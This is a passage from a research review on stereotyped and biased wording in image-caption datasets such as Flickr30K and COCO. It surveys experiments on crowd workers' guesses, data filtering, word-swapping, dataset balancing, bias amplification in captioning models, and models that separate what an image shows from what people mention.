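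The gap is also much smaller than in the captions of Flickr30K's babies and COCO's people. Those captions mentioned race roughly 20 times as often for Black people as for white people, compared with 1.2 times as often in the American descriptions of the portraits. The comparison is rough because the pictures and the people in them differ, but the task probably explains much of the change. Flickr30K writers had one short sentence for a whole scene, while someone who needs ten labels for a person in a grey T-shirt soon runs out of other things to mention, so "white" becomes worth writing.

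The length of the task affected guesses as well. Only 3% of American workers began with an abstract label, but 55% of their descriptions had one by the tenth. Some increase is inevitable, since ten labels give ten chances. If every label had the same independent 3% chance of being abstract, the figure after ten labels would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

The real figure is twice as high, so workers became more likely to guess as they went on. Asking for fewer labels, as the researchers suggest, could therefore reduce guesses about character, but it would reduce mentions of race less because race labels came early.

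### Who is writing

Results were similar in the two countries. American workers mentioned gender, race, shape and emotion somewhat more often, and Indian workers made more judgements, but most differences were only a few percentage points. Workers in both countries singled out Asian women in much the same way. This is some evidence that the habit is shared across countries, although both groups worked in English, on the same platform and with American portraits.

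The worker's own race and gender had less consistent effects. In the 2018 experiment, white men who saw the tags described other white men more abstractly than anyone else. With the portraits, white American men did the opposite, using abstract labels in 48% of their descriptions of white men, the lowest figure for any group, compared with 82% for white women and 80% for Latina women. White women used abstract labels at similar rates for every group, from 52% to 61%.

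The researchers suggest that men draw more inferences about women than about men. That doesn't fit all their figures, since white men used abstract labels less often for Asian women (56%) than for Asian men (69%). The sample is also small. White men wrote 286 descriptions, perhaps 40 of them of white women. Each worker could describe 20 portraits, so as few as 15 men could have written all 286. The difference between how male and female workers described white women is of borderline statistical significance (*z* = 1.94), and it is one of eight such comparisons.

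These experiments give little reason to expect that recruiting a more varied group of workers, as van Miltenburg advised, would cancel out the stereotypes.

Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues (2024), in *A Crowdsourcing Approach for Identifying Potential Stereotypes in the Collected Data*, combine workers' free labels with multiple-choice questions about the same picture, and use the answers to check whether the labels match stereotypes about gender, age and body weight. This lets researchers find doubtful labels without changing them.

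### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Whether workers' guesses are errors depends on what the workers were supposed to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to collect labels. Descriptive annotation encourages workers to give their own views, so the data serve as a survey of what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, workers apply a single view set out in the guidelines. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as a case for prescriptive annotation, since a moderation system has to apply one policy to every post.

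This work is about labelling text, but the distinction also applies to captions. A descriptive task might ask workers to write what they would tell a friend about the photograph, and "her boss" would then count as a finding. A prescriptive task might forbid them to state who manages whom unless a badge or sign shows it, so "her boss" would be a mistake without that evidence.

Flickr30K combines two conflicting approaches. Its makers set a prescriptive rule against unfounded assumptions, but van Miltenburg later treated the captions as a survey. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to aim for one approach and document the choice. On that advice, a researcher who wants to preserve people's real descriptions should collect them for that purpose rather than rely on captions from workers who were trying to pass a quality check.

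One drawback of prescriptive captions is that nobody can tell whether a worker who wrote "a man" instead of "her boss" suppressed a guess or never made one. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that labelling projects usually lose the link between a label and the guideline behind it, and proposes that workers record both. Caption writers could similarly record when they applied a rule about rank. The dataset would then keep some trace of the expectation without repeating it in the caption.

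There is some evidence that specific instructions change what workers write. The Japanese workers who captioned COCO stopped writing "foreign" and "overseas" after the researchers told them to. *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd* (Hu and Strout, 2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to think of stereotypes that might appear in an image dataset. In the first round, 16% of the answers were shorter than three words. Hu and Strout then asked for situations that a photograph could show, with a brief explanation of each, and the share fell to 5.4%. The second figure seems to count the explanations as answers too, which would lower it. The workers did respond to a clearer request, but longer answers are not necessarily less biased.

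Training might do more than instructions. Stewart and colleagues (2010) developed a technique in which people practise explaining negative behaviour by members of another group through their situation rather than their character. They predicted that extensive practice would reduce automatic stereotyping. This is different from reducing stereotypes in captions, because a worker could learn not to write "boss" while still associating men with management as strongly as before, or could lose some of that association and still write the word because it makes a good sentence.

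### From portraits to ordinary photographs

These habits vary more in size than in direction. People found negations more fitting for surprising behaviour in five languages, and workers in two countries singled out Asian faces, but the effects ranged from large to barely detectable, and the in-group preference reversed between two tasks. A dataset therefore has no single rate of stereotyped wording to preserve. Captions can represent how certain people describe certain pictures under certain instructions, which is a narrower claim than van Miltenburg's phrase about how people actually describe images.

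The portraits are also a poor guide to the guesses that worried him most, because most of his six categories of unwarranted inference need a scene. A picture of one person in front of a white wall has no employee, game or child that could lead a worker to call that person a boss, a spectator or a mother. The reasons for guessing may differ too. Workers may guess about character in a portrait because they have nothing better to write, but guess about rank in a busy office because it turns a confusing picture into a story. An instruction that stops one kind of guess might therefore not stop the other.

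A more direct experiment would use pairs of ordinary scenes, such as two photographs of an office in which a man and a woman swap positions. One randomly chosen group of workers would get Flickr30K's original instructions, a second would write for a named reader, and a third would get an explicit rule about rank and family ties. If all three groups described the man as the boss equally often, van Miltenburg would have good reason to call this habit part of how people describe images.

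## Experiments that remove or rewrite training data

Van Miltenburg worried about the data, but readers see only the captions a model writes. The size of an edit to the training captions may not predict how much the model's output changes. Researchers have tried deleting, rewriting and balancing training data, but mostly with ordinary text or with models that match pictures to captions rather than write them.

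### Deleting text

Developers of language models delete a lot of text before training. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports to learn how. Some developers drop every sentence that contains a word from a list. Others use a program called a classifier to score text for toxicity, or keep only pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The developers of ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no method in their reports.

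The researchers then ran seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 web pages each. To see whose mentions the filters removed, they matched names in the text with entries in Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and origin. In the table, "post-colonial" is the researchers' term for, roughly, people from formerly colonized countries and ethnic minorities in the West.

| Filter | Western men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial men removed | Post-colonial women removed |
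|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The list of obscene words removed women at nearly twice the rate of men, while the two quality filters removed more men. The obscenity list's most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude". Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whom the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed.

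Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically make women more underrepresented. The rates support this, but the effect on the whole collection is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and would account for 21.2% after the obscenity list was applied. The Reddit-based filter would raise their share to 24.7%, a much larger change, although its purpose is unrelated to gender. That filter is also poor at removing harmful text, since it kept 69% of the sentences that the word lists and classifiers had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

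These filters would do little about the captions that worried van Miltenburg. "A worker is being scolded by her boss" contains no obscenity or slur. One of the most common matches on the hate-speech list was "married to", so filtering with that list would delete plain statements about couples but keep the caption about the boss. The study only counted names and did not train a model, so it can show whose names are removed from the data but not what a model would write afterwards.

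### Keeping the bad examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data rather than removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

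They expected this to help because of how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal numbers, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with length one, its entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*.

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them or its opposite. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training text, pushing a model away from it may therefore also disturb unrelated concepts.

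The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' responses to ToxiGen, a set of prompts about social groups. Steering shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. Preference training teaches a model with pairs of better and worse answers.

| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
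| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on data with 10% 4chan content was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Strong steering made it worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23 (lower is better). With weak steering, its loss was only 2.65, and it was still less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, which had a loss of 2.88.

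Adding more 4chan data helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan data and then rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. With preference training, ToxiGen scores were lowest at 15%. These thresholds come from one small model, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own by experiment.

This is encouraging for van Miltenburg's hope that a model could learn from a mixture of facts and stereotypes without repeating the stereotypes. Toxicity and stereotyping overlap, since much toxic text is about social groups. Li and colleagues think their techniques could apply to broader definitions of bias, but leave open whether the benefit extends to features other than toxicity.

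It may not extend to most stereotyped captions. The researchers used 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless to locate toxicity inside the models. People can usually recognize abuse from the text alone, but "her boss" may be correct for one photograph and a guess for another, so labellers would have to judge each caption together with its picture. Linguistic bias is even harder to label, because people can detect it only by comparing many captions, like those of Flickr30K's babies. Developers also want almost no toxic output, whereas a captioning system should sometimes write "boss". Toxicity is therefore a reasonable proxy for insults such as "trash", which some of Flickr30K's writers used for people, but a poor one for guesses about rank or family.

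### Swapping the words

Counterfactual data augmentation copies a sentence and swaps the words for social groups in the copy, so that "He is a software developer" also yields "She is a software developer". The two-sided version keeps both sentences, while the one-sided version replaces the original with the copy. If 80 of 100 sentences about developers say "he" and 20 say "she", the two-sided version produces 200 sentences with 100 of each. The one-sided version reaches the same balance by changing 30 of the 80.

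Swapping gendered words can make a caption false. In the first caption of image 8063007, it produces a blond boy and a bald woman with her arms crossed, who are not in the photograph. The third caption, about a manager and an employee, contains no gendered word, so a program would leave that guess about rank unchanged. Swapping can change how often men and women are called the boss across a dataset, but it does not stop anyone from guessing that someone in a picture is the boss.

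Swapped sentences also cause trouble in ordinary text, where no photograph contradicts them. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that such sentences can be too simple and ignore the social context of the changed words. They then differ from the text the model first learned from, so fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller collection) can make the model worse at ordinary language.

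To remedy this, they have a larger language model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then estimate how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each rewritten sentence by generating several rephrasings and grouping those that mean the same thing. If the rephrasings have many different meanings, the sentence is ambiguous for that model. The researchers discard the most ambiguous sentences, for example the top 30%. In tests on five small models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced gender bias more than plain swapping did and preserved the models' language ability.

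The extra context would be a bad idea for captions. A language model that expanded "A woman talks to a man" without the picture as input would have to invent details, and van Miltenburg complained about invented details.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the main bias tests in this experiment, also cannot settle his question about representativeness. They measure how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than an alternative, and the ideal score is 50%. A model that faithfully reproduced human stereotypes would therefore score badly by design. A score closer to 50% shows that the model leans less towards either kind of sentence, which may well be desirable, but it does not measure how closely the model still matches the way people write.

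### The Fraunhofer pipeline

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) combined deletion with swapping. Most of them work at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. They started with about 50 million tokens, or word pieces, from news, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model proposes words for each group, such as "bride" and "groom", and a person checks them. This gave 142 pairs for gender.
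2. A program flags every sentence that contains one of the words and counts them. It found 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones.
3. A small language model picks out flagged sentences that may express a stereotype. A larger one then notes features of the wording, such as whether the sentence generalizes about a group, and a formula turns these into a score from 0 to 1. The program deletes sentences above a threshold.
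4. The program swaps group words in some of the remaining sentences to make the groups more equal.

The features in the third step come from the framework in Beukeboom and Burgers's review of stereotypes in language, so the detector looks for more than rude words. On 134 sentences of real text, it agreed with human judgments about 80% of the time. It still raised many false alarms, which the researchers accept because deleting too many sentences does not interfere with reducing bias. But for anyone who wants the data to represent how people write, each false alarm removes a sentence that should have stayed.

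The pipeline deleted 13,452 sentences for gender, or 2.6% of those it had flagged. For age the figure was 3.4% and for religion 7.8%. It then swapped words in two ways. The plain method picked replacements at random from the word lists. The careful method skipped sentences about politics or history, usually let a language model choose the replacement, and had a language model check the result. One person judged 100 sentences for each method and attribute:

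| Attribute | Plain swaps: sentences changed | Plain swaps: judged correct | Careful swaps: sentences changed | Careful swaps: judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 190,000 | 40% | 80,000 | 77% |
| Age | 18,000 | 23% | 1,300 | 78% |
| Religion | 6,100 | 6% | 1,200 | 46% |

Some of the careful method's accuracy comes from changing fewer sentences, since correctly leaving a sentence alone counted as a success. Görge and colleagues explain that gender is easier because English sentences contain "he" or "she" whether or not gender matters, whereas writers seldom mention a person's age or religion unless it is relevant.

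The imbalance score is the total variation distance between the groups' actual shares and equal shares. For gender, it fell from 0.216 to 0.121 with plain swaps and to 0.080 with careful ones. The plain swaps seem to have overshot, because they changed male words into female ones in 190,000 sentences, enough to put female words in the majority. A distance of 0.121 would then mean that about 62% of the gendered words were female, compared with 28% originally. The score is the same whether women or men are in excess, so it does not show this change of 34 percentage points from what people had written.

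The researchers next fine-tuned three language models on the edited text for gender. They also fine-tuned the same models on a similar amount of unaltered text, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out. These are the results for the largest, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test and ideal score | Before fine-tuning | Unaltered text | Plain swaps | Careful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (0.5) | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
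| BBQ, ambiguous questions about gender (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Skew for typically male jobs (0) | 0.29 male | 0.30 male | 0.14 female | 0.03 male |
| Skew for typically female jobs (0) | 0.21 female | 0.10 female | 0.35 female | 0.24 female |

Fine-tuning on either edited version of the text improved the original model's results on the first two tests. Fine-tuning on the unaltered text improved them more, so the gains came from fine-tuning and not from the edits. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 60% to 54% with the unaltered text and to between 54% and 55% with the edited versions.

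The last two rows show that the edits did affect the model. They come from a test in which the model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a" 100 times for each of 20 jobs. After training on the edited text, the model used more female words for every type of job. This nearly removed the skew for typically male jobs when the swaps were careful, but increased it for typically female jobs.

Görge and colleagues offer several reasons why the bias tests did not improve consistently. The models had already learned stereotypes from far larger datasets, and removing some from a small dataset does not make a model unlearn them. One-sided swapping added sentences about women without correcting the existing stereotypes about them. The tests also measure different things, from toxic completions to preferences between two sentences, so a model can improve on one test and not on another.

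### Balancing pictures and captions

Some of these problems should be smaller if researchers balance the data before a model has learned anything. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tried this with CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and trained more than 150 models. They measured the association between gender and a job as

|*P*(job | man) − *P*(job | woman)|,

the difference between how often the job goes with men and how often it goes with women. An algorithm gave each pair of image and text a weight that would bring such differences in the data close to zero. The researchers then used the weights to choose which examples to keep, dropping about 10%.

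The clearest figures are for SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind. The researchers showed it one photograph of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given job. For the most skewed job, on one set of faces, the model picked the favoured gender about 69% of the time before balancing and about 65% afterwards. The gap between the genders fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, so most of the skew remained.

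Balancing made CLIP worse at finding the right caption for a photograph. Balancing had removed a disproportionate number of images of people, who appear in more than 40% of the images in COCO, one of the test sets. The problem did not recur with SigLIP, which was trained on data without badly matched pairs. SigLIP ranked a correct human caption in its top five for 86.0% of COCO photographs before balancing and 87.1% after. This is indirect evidence that balancing need not make a model worse at learning how people describe pictures, but the model only chose among captions and did not write any.

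CLIP's general preference for "man" over "woman" in unrelated pictures depended mostly on the last data it learned from, even if that was only 10% of its training. Its associations between gender and jobs changed slowly, in line with the total time spent on balanced data. This fits the Fraunhofer result, where a short round of fine-tuning moved the language models towards women in general without separating women from typically female jobs.

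Gender's many proxies are another obstacle. A model might associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. So Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried to break the links between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the general preference for men but made the associations with jobs harder to remove, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

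In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), Meister, Zhao and colleagues showed how widespread such cues are. They trained classifiers to tell COCO images of men from images of women, hiding more and more of each image. Performance is again measured by AUC, where guessing scores 50%.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The picture with the person under a rectangle | 70.8% |
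| Only the positions of the person's joints and facial features | 64.8% |
| Only the average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

Average colour helps predict gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. The researchers also examined a popular method for removing gender from images and found that 77% of the information it removed came from the scene rather than the person. They concluded that removing every such cue is largely infeasible because recognizing objects requires some of the same information.

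That conclusion is about making a model blind to gender, which is a more ambitious aim than editing captions. A researcher can change "her boss" to "a man" without hiding anyone's gender. But a model trained on the edited captions could still learn which scenes are associated with men, and write "man" for an indistinct figure in an office.

### What models do with unaltered captions

Leaving the captions unedited does not guarantee human-like output either, because models can exaggerate patterns in their training data, an effect called bias amplification. *Women Also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) gives a hypothetical example. If 70% of training images with umbrellas include a woman and 30% include a man, a model might describe a woman in 85% of new umbrella images and a man in 15%.

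A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose that 70% of the people with umbrellas in the data are women, and that a model can make out the umbrella but not the person. If it writes "woman" at random 70% of the time and "man" otherwise, it will be right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. If it always writes "woman", it will be right in 70%. A system that chooses the most probable word will therefore exaggerate a majority in the data.

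Among captions that mentioned a person with an umbrella, 40% of those written by people used a female word, compared with 64% of those from an ordinary captioning model. For motorcycles, 40% of the human captions and 81% of the model's used a male word. People often wrote neutral words such as "person", so some of the gap may come from the model using fewer neutral words rather than from mistakes about gender. The model also used the wrong gender for 34% of the women and 4% of the men.

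Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, argue that earlier measures of how much captioning models amplify bias either ignore the meaning of a caption or cannot identify where the amplification comes from. They propose a measure that accounts for meaning and identifies the source, and they test it on gender and race in COCO. Older estimates of amplification may therefore be unreliable.

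Outright mistakes about gender have become much rarer. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six openly available vision-language models on COCO photographs of one person. The error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, compared with 30 for the 2018 model. Both studies counted a neutral word as correct, but they used different selections of photographs.

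However, a model can avoid mistakes in captions and still show these associations strongly when it must pick a pronoun. Xiang and colleagues also had the models choose between "his" and "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her patient". One model's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, and another's was 36 points higher for men.

A few examples in the prompt can also change the bias without retraining. In a similar pronoun task, one model's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After the model received eight examples that all showed women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. The shifts were smaller in captioning, and standard quality scores such as BLEU stayed stable while the bias changed. The study measured differences in error rates and did not compare the output with the training data, so it does not show whether today's models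 still amplify the biases they learn.

Models can also lose much of the variety in human descriptions, even when trained on unaltered captions. In 2020, van Miltenburg examined nine captioning systems trained on the original COCO captions. None of them used 26 of the 40 kinds of modifier that van Miltenburg had listed from human descriptions. Of 48 words for a person's build, the systems used only "big", "small" and "tiny", and sometimes in phrases like "a big crowd". Even the system that used the most modifiers had about one for every seven labels.

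All nine systems were trained on the same captions, so the training data cannot explain why some used a wider range of modifiers than others. Some used only three kinds. The system with the widest range was trained against a second network, a method meant to make captions more human-like, and van Miltenburg thinks this may be why. The training method can therefore have a large effect on how much of the variety in human captions a system reproduces, even without any edits to the captions.

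Those systems are old, and van Miltenburg made no claim about later ones. Newer models such as InternVL3, which captioned the people in LAION-400M, clearly produce more detailed descriptions. These could still use a narrower range of words than human descriptions do, and checking would require a new count of the words in both for the same pictures.

Most of these experiments never checked how closely a model's output matched human descriptions:

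| Study | Change | Comparison with human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Deletes text | None; no model trained |
| Li and colleagues | Add toxic text | None; toxicity and general language quality |
| Parihar and colleagues | Swap and rewrite text | None; bias and general language quality |
| Görge and colleagues | Delete and swap text | None; bias and common-sense completion |
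| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Balance images and text | Indirect, through matching photographs with human captions |
| Meister and colleagues | Hide parts of images | None; how well a classifier detects gender |
| Xiang and colleagues | Add examples to the prompt | Indirect, through BLEU; bias measured as error gaps |
| van Miltenburg | None | Direct, for kinds of modifier |
| Hendricks and colleagues | Balance images | Direct, for words about gender |

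Hendricks and colleagues are the only researchers in the table who both altered the training data and compared the resulting captions directly with human ones. They resampled the images so that the model trained on as many pictures of women as of men. For each set of captions, they divided the number that mentioned women by the number that mentioned men. On ordinary test images, the model's ratio differed from the human one by 0.14 with or without balancing. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men, the difference shrank from 0.51 to 0.47. By this measure, balancing did not make the captions less like human ones. But it hardly made them fairer, as the share of women for whom the model used the wrong gender fell only from 34.1% to 33.8%.

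## Models that separate what an image shows from what people say about it

An ordinary captioning model learns a single mixture of what pictures show and what people say about them, whether or not researchers edit its training captions. A researcher could instead keep the captions and give the model two outputs, one for what is in the picture and one for what people would write. Van Miltenburg asked for something like this in 2016. He pointed out that art historians and librarians had long divided descriptions into levels, from physical features up to context, whereas the neural networks of the time went straight from picture to sentence.

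Van Miltenburg and colleagues later borrowed three such levels from the art historian Erwin Panofsky. The lowest covers facts and mood, the next adds knowledge of the culture, and the highest interprets the picture's significance. Recognizing a street organ takes some cultural knowledge, which the Dutch workers had and the Americans lacked. "Her boss" also goes beyond shapes and colours, but cultural knowledge could not establish that the man in image 8063007 manages the woman. A useful model would have to distinguish that guess from descriptions that rely on cultural knowledge, such as "street organ", and from visible details, such as the crossed arms.

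### Why people leave things out

Reporting bias, the gap between what is present and what people mention, affects all writing. For example, the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", and "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain such gaps using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Speakers try to be relevant, say only what they have evidence for, and give no more or less information than the listener needs. Someone who sees six cats may write "a group of cats", because few readers care about the number. People also rarely mention what is absent, such as the lack of parrots in a photo of a dog and a cat.

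Kamath and colleagues searched several datasets for words that express number, position, negation or time, and checked samples of the matches by hand. They estimate that about 10% of COCO captions include a count and 4% describe where one thing is relative to another. Only about 0.1% contain a negation that describes the picture, and another 0.1% describe what happened before or will happen after. Even statements about position make up only 0.1% of LAION's web text.

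They then paid people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. Writers for PixMo, a newer dataset, are asked to give counts and positions. The last row of the table comes from instructions to include all four kinds of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| PixMo | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
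| All four requested | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

People evidently can write about all of these things, and what they leave out depends heavily on the task. A model that learns from COCO captions what people mention is therefore learning what they mention under COCO's instructions. The task also affects what negations can show about stereotypes. "Without utensils" reveals an expectation because nobody asked the writer for a negation. If half the captions contain a negation because the instructions requested one, those negations reveal much less.

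### The presence-and-mention model

Some months before van Miltenburg's paper, *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) presented a model with two outputs. In one of its examples, people call a yellow Vespa yellow but seldom describe bananas that way, so an ordinary classifier trained on captions learns that bananas are not yellow.

For each word, let *z* be 1 if the thing is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, and let *y* be 1 if people mention it. Then, for an image *I*,

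*h*(*y* | *I*) = Σⱼ *r*(*y* | *z* = *j*, *I*) · *v*(*z* = *j* | *I*).

*v* is the probability that the thing is visible, *r* is the probability that people mention it given whether it is visible, and *h* is the overall probability of a mention. The sum is over the two values of *z*.

Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that the bananas in a picture are yellow. People mention the colour 20% of the time if it is there and 1% of the time if it isn't. Then

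*h* = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.181.

The model can estimate both that the bananas are almost certainly yellow and that people will probably not say so. An ordinary classifier gives only the 18% probability that people will call them yellow.

The probability that people mention something depends on the whole picture. People ignore a fence at a football match but mention one between a person and a bear. When Misra and colleagues made *r* the same for every picture, the model lost nearly all of its advantage.

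The training data record only what people mentioned, not what was there. For each photograph, the network computes *v* and *r*, combines them into *h*, and compares *h* with the words in the captions. It then adjusts both parts to reduce the error. But different combinations of *v* and *r* can give the same *h*. If *v* is 0.181 and people always mention what is there and never what isn't, *h* is again 0.181, so the captions fit that explanation just as well.

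To address this, Misra and colleagues fixed *r* during the first two passes through the data so that every visible thing counted as mentioned, and let it change only in the last two. In their best version, *v* also came from 144 separate regions of the picture, while *r* came from an average over all of them. This probably encourages *v* to respond to objects and *r* to the overall scene, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will correctly separate what is visible from what people mention.

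They trained the model on about 80,000 COCO photographs and the 1,000 most common words in the captions. They scored it by mean average precision. For each word, the model ranks the test pictures and scores 100 if all the correct ones come first. The final score is the average over all words. They tested the model separately against the words in human captions and against COCO's object labels, which list what is in each picture whether or not anyone mentioned it.

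| Output | Test against captions (1,000 words) | Test against object labels (73 kinds of object) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 34.0 | 63.7 |
| Visible presence, *v* | 35.1 | 66.8 |
| Human mention, *h* | 36.3 | 66.5 |
| Model trained on the object labels | not tested | 76.3 |

Each output did best on the test that matched it, although *v* beat *h* on objects by only 0.3 points. An ordinary model with as many extra parameters scored 33.8 on the captions, so the gains did not come from making the network bigger. The model learned to separate presence from mention without true labels, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between the ordinary model and one trained on them.

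### From omissions to guesses

Some linguistic bias fits this model well. Writers who treat white as the default may not mention that a person is white, much as they don't mention that a banana is yellow. Flickr30K's captions mention ethnicity more often for Black babies than for white ones. If skin colour is equally visible in both, the whole difference belongs in *r*.

However, the model might not find this solution without more data. Only five of the 504 photographs of white babies have a description that mentions the baby is white, which gives the model very few examples for learning what "white" looks like. A low *v* would explain so few mentions just as well as a low *r*. Skin tone ratings, like those that Zhao and colleagues collected for COCO, would resolve this ambiguity by supplying *z* directly.

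"Boss" is harder because the writers are adding something the image doesn't show. The equation allows people to mention things that are absent, but training would be unlikely to use that part correctly. The network starts by treating mentions as evidence of presence, so it would learn that suits, offices and crossed arms go with "boss", and nothing in the captions would correct it. The output meant to show what is visible would then contain the stereotype, labelled as if it were a fact.

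*z* also can't represent a picture that doesn't show whether anyone is a boss, because a value of 0 means that no boss is present. A researcher could add a third value, "undetermined", and sum over all three. The correct value for image 8063007 would be "undetermined", because the picture doesn't show the man's rank. Two of its five captions contain the word "boss", so the probability of a mention would be about 0.4.

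The third value would have to come from something other than the captions. The easiest option is for the researcher to list words for rank, family ties and similar matters, and assume they are undetermined unless the picture contains specific evidence, such as a badge. This would miss any guess that isn't on the list.

Another option is to pay annotators to compare each phrase with its photograph and mark it as visible, supported by evidence or guessed. Van Miltenburg's six categories would be a reasonable basis for the guidelines, though annotators would disagree about cases such as his "policemen" example. Asking the people in the photographs who manages whom would show how often the guesses are right, but even a correct guess would describe something the picture doesn't show.

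### Modelling the people who write

The probability *h* describes an average writer, so it doesn't show how writers differ. Suppose that in each of two office photographs, half the writers call the man the boss. The same people may do so both times while the others never guess, or everyone may guess about half the time. A researcher who wants to recruit careful writers needs to know which is true, but *h* is the same in both cases.

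Much of the research on this problem concerns text. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) organized a competition on datasets covering matters such as irony and sarcasm. Systems predicted how a group's answers would divide in one task and what each person would answer in the other. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a large language model ten of a person's earlier answers as examples and had it predict that person's other answers. When they added up these individual predictions, they also got competitive predictions for the group.

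*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few facts about a person could replace those earlier answers. It used about 147,000 ratings of texts, for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, from 2,614 people. The researchers trained a language model on the text alone, on the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or on the text plus an identification number for the rater. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, the demographic facts improved predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Neither improved predictions for people who were not in the training data.

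The small benefit from demographic facts came mostly from raters whose unusual combination of traits effectively identified them as individuals. Records of workers' age and gender, which van Miltenburg wanted, are useful for describing a dataset, but if caption writers are like these raters, such records will not predict who guesses that the man is the boss.

A separate model for each person also needs plenty of data from each. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on each group of people who tended to agree with one another. To form the groups, they used a standard clustering algorithm, with the distance between two people defined as 1 − κ, where κ is their agreement beyond chance. Across 15 datasets of text about sentiment, emotion or hate speech, a vote among the group models beat a single model trained on majority answers in 11 datasets.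 It also beat a vote among models of individuals in 11.

For sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, both alternatives scored about 24 out of 100 and the group models scored 51. One person had supplied 46% of the answers and another only 4%, too few to model that person well. But Belay and colleagues scored the final vote against the majority's answers, so their results show that groups help a system recover the majority view, not that they preserve the minority view. If one group of caption writers never guessed at rank, a system could model that group perfectly and still let the other groups outvote it.

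Separate outputs would be more useful for captions than a vote. A developer could write captions with the careful group's model and use all the groups' models to interpret other people's captions. None of these experiments tried this, and captions can vary far more than ratings on a five-point scale.

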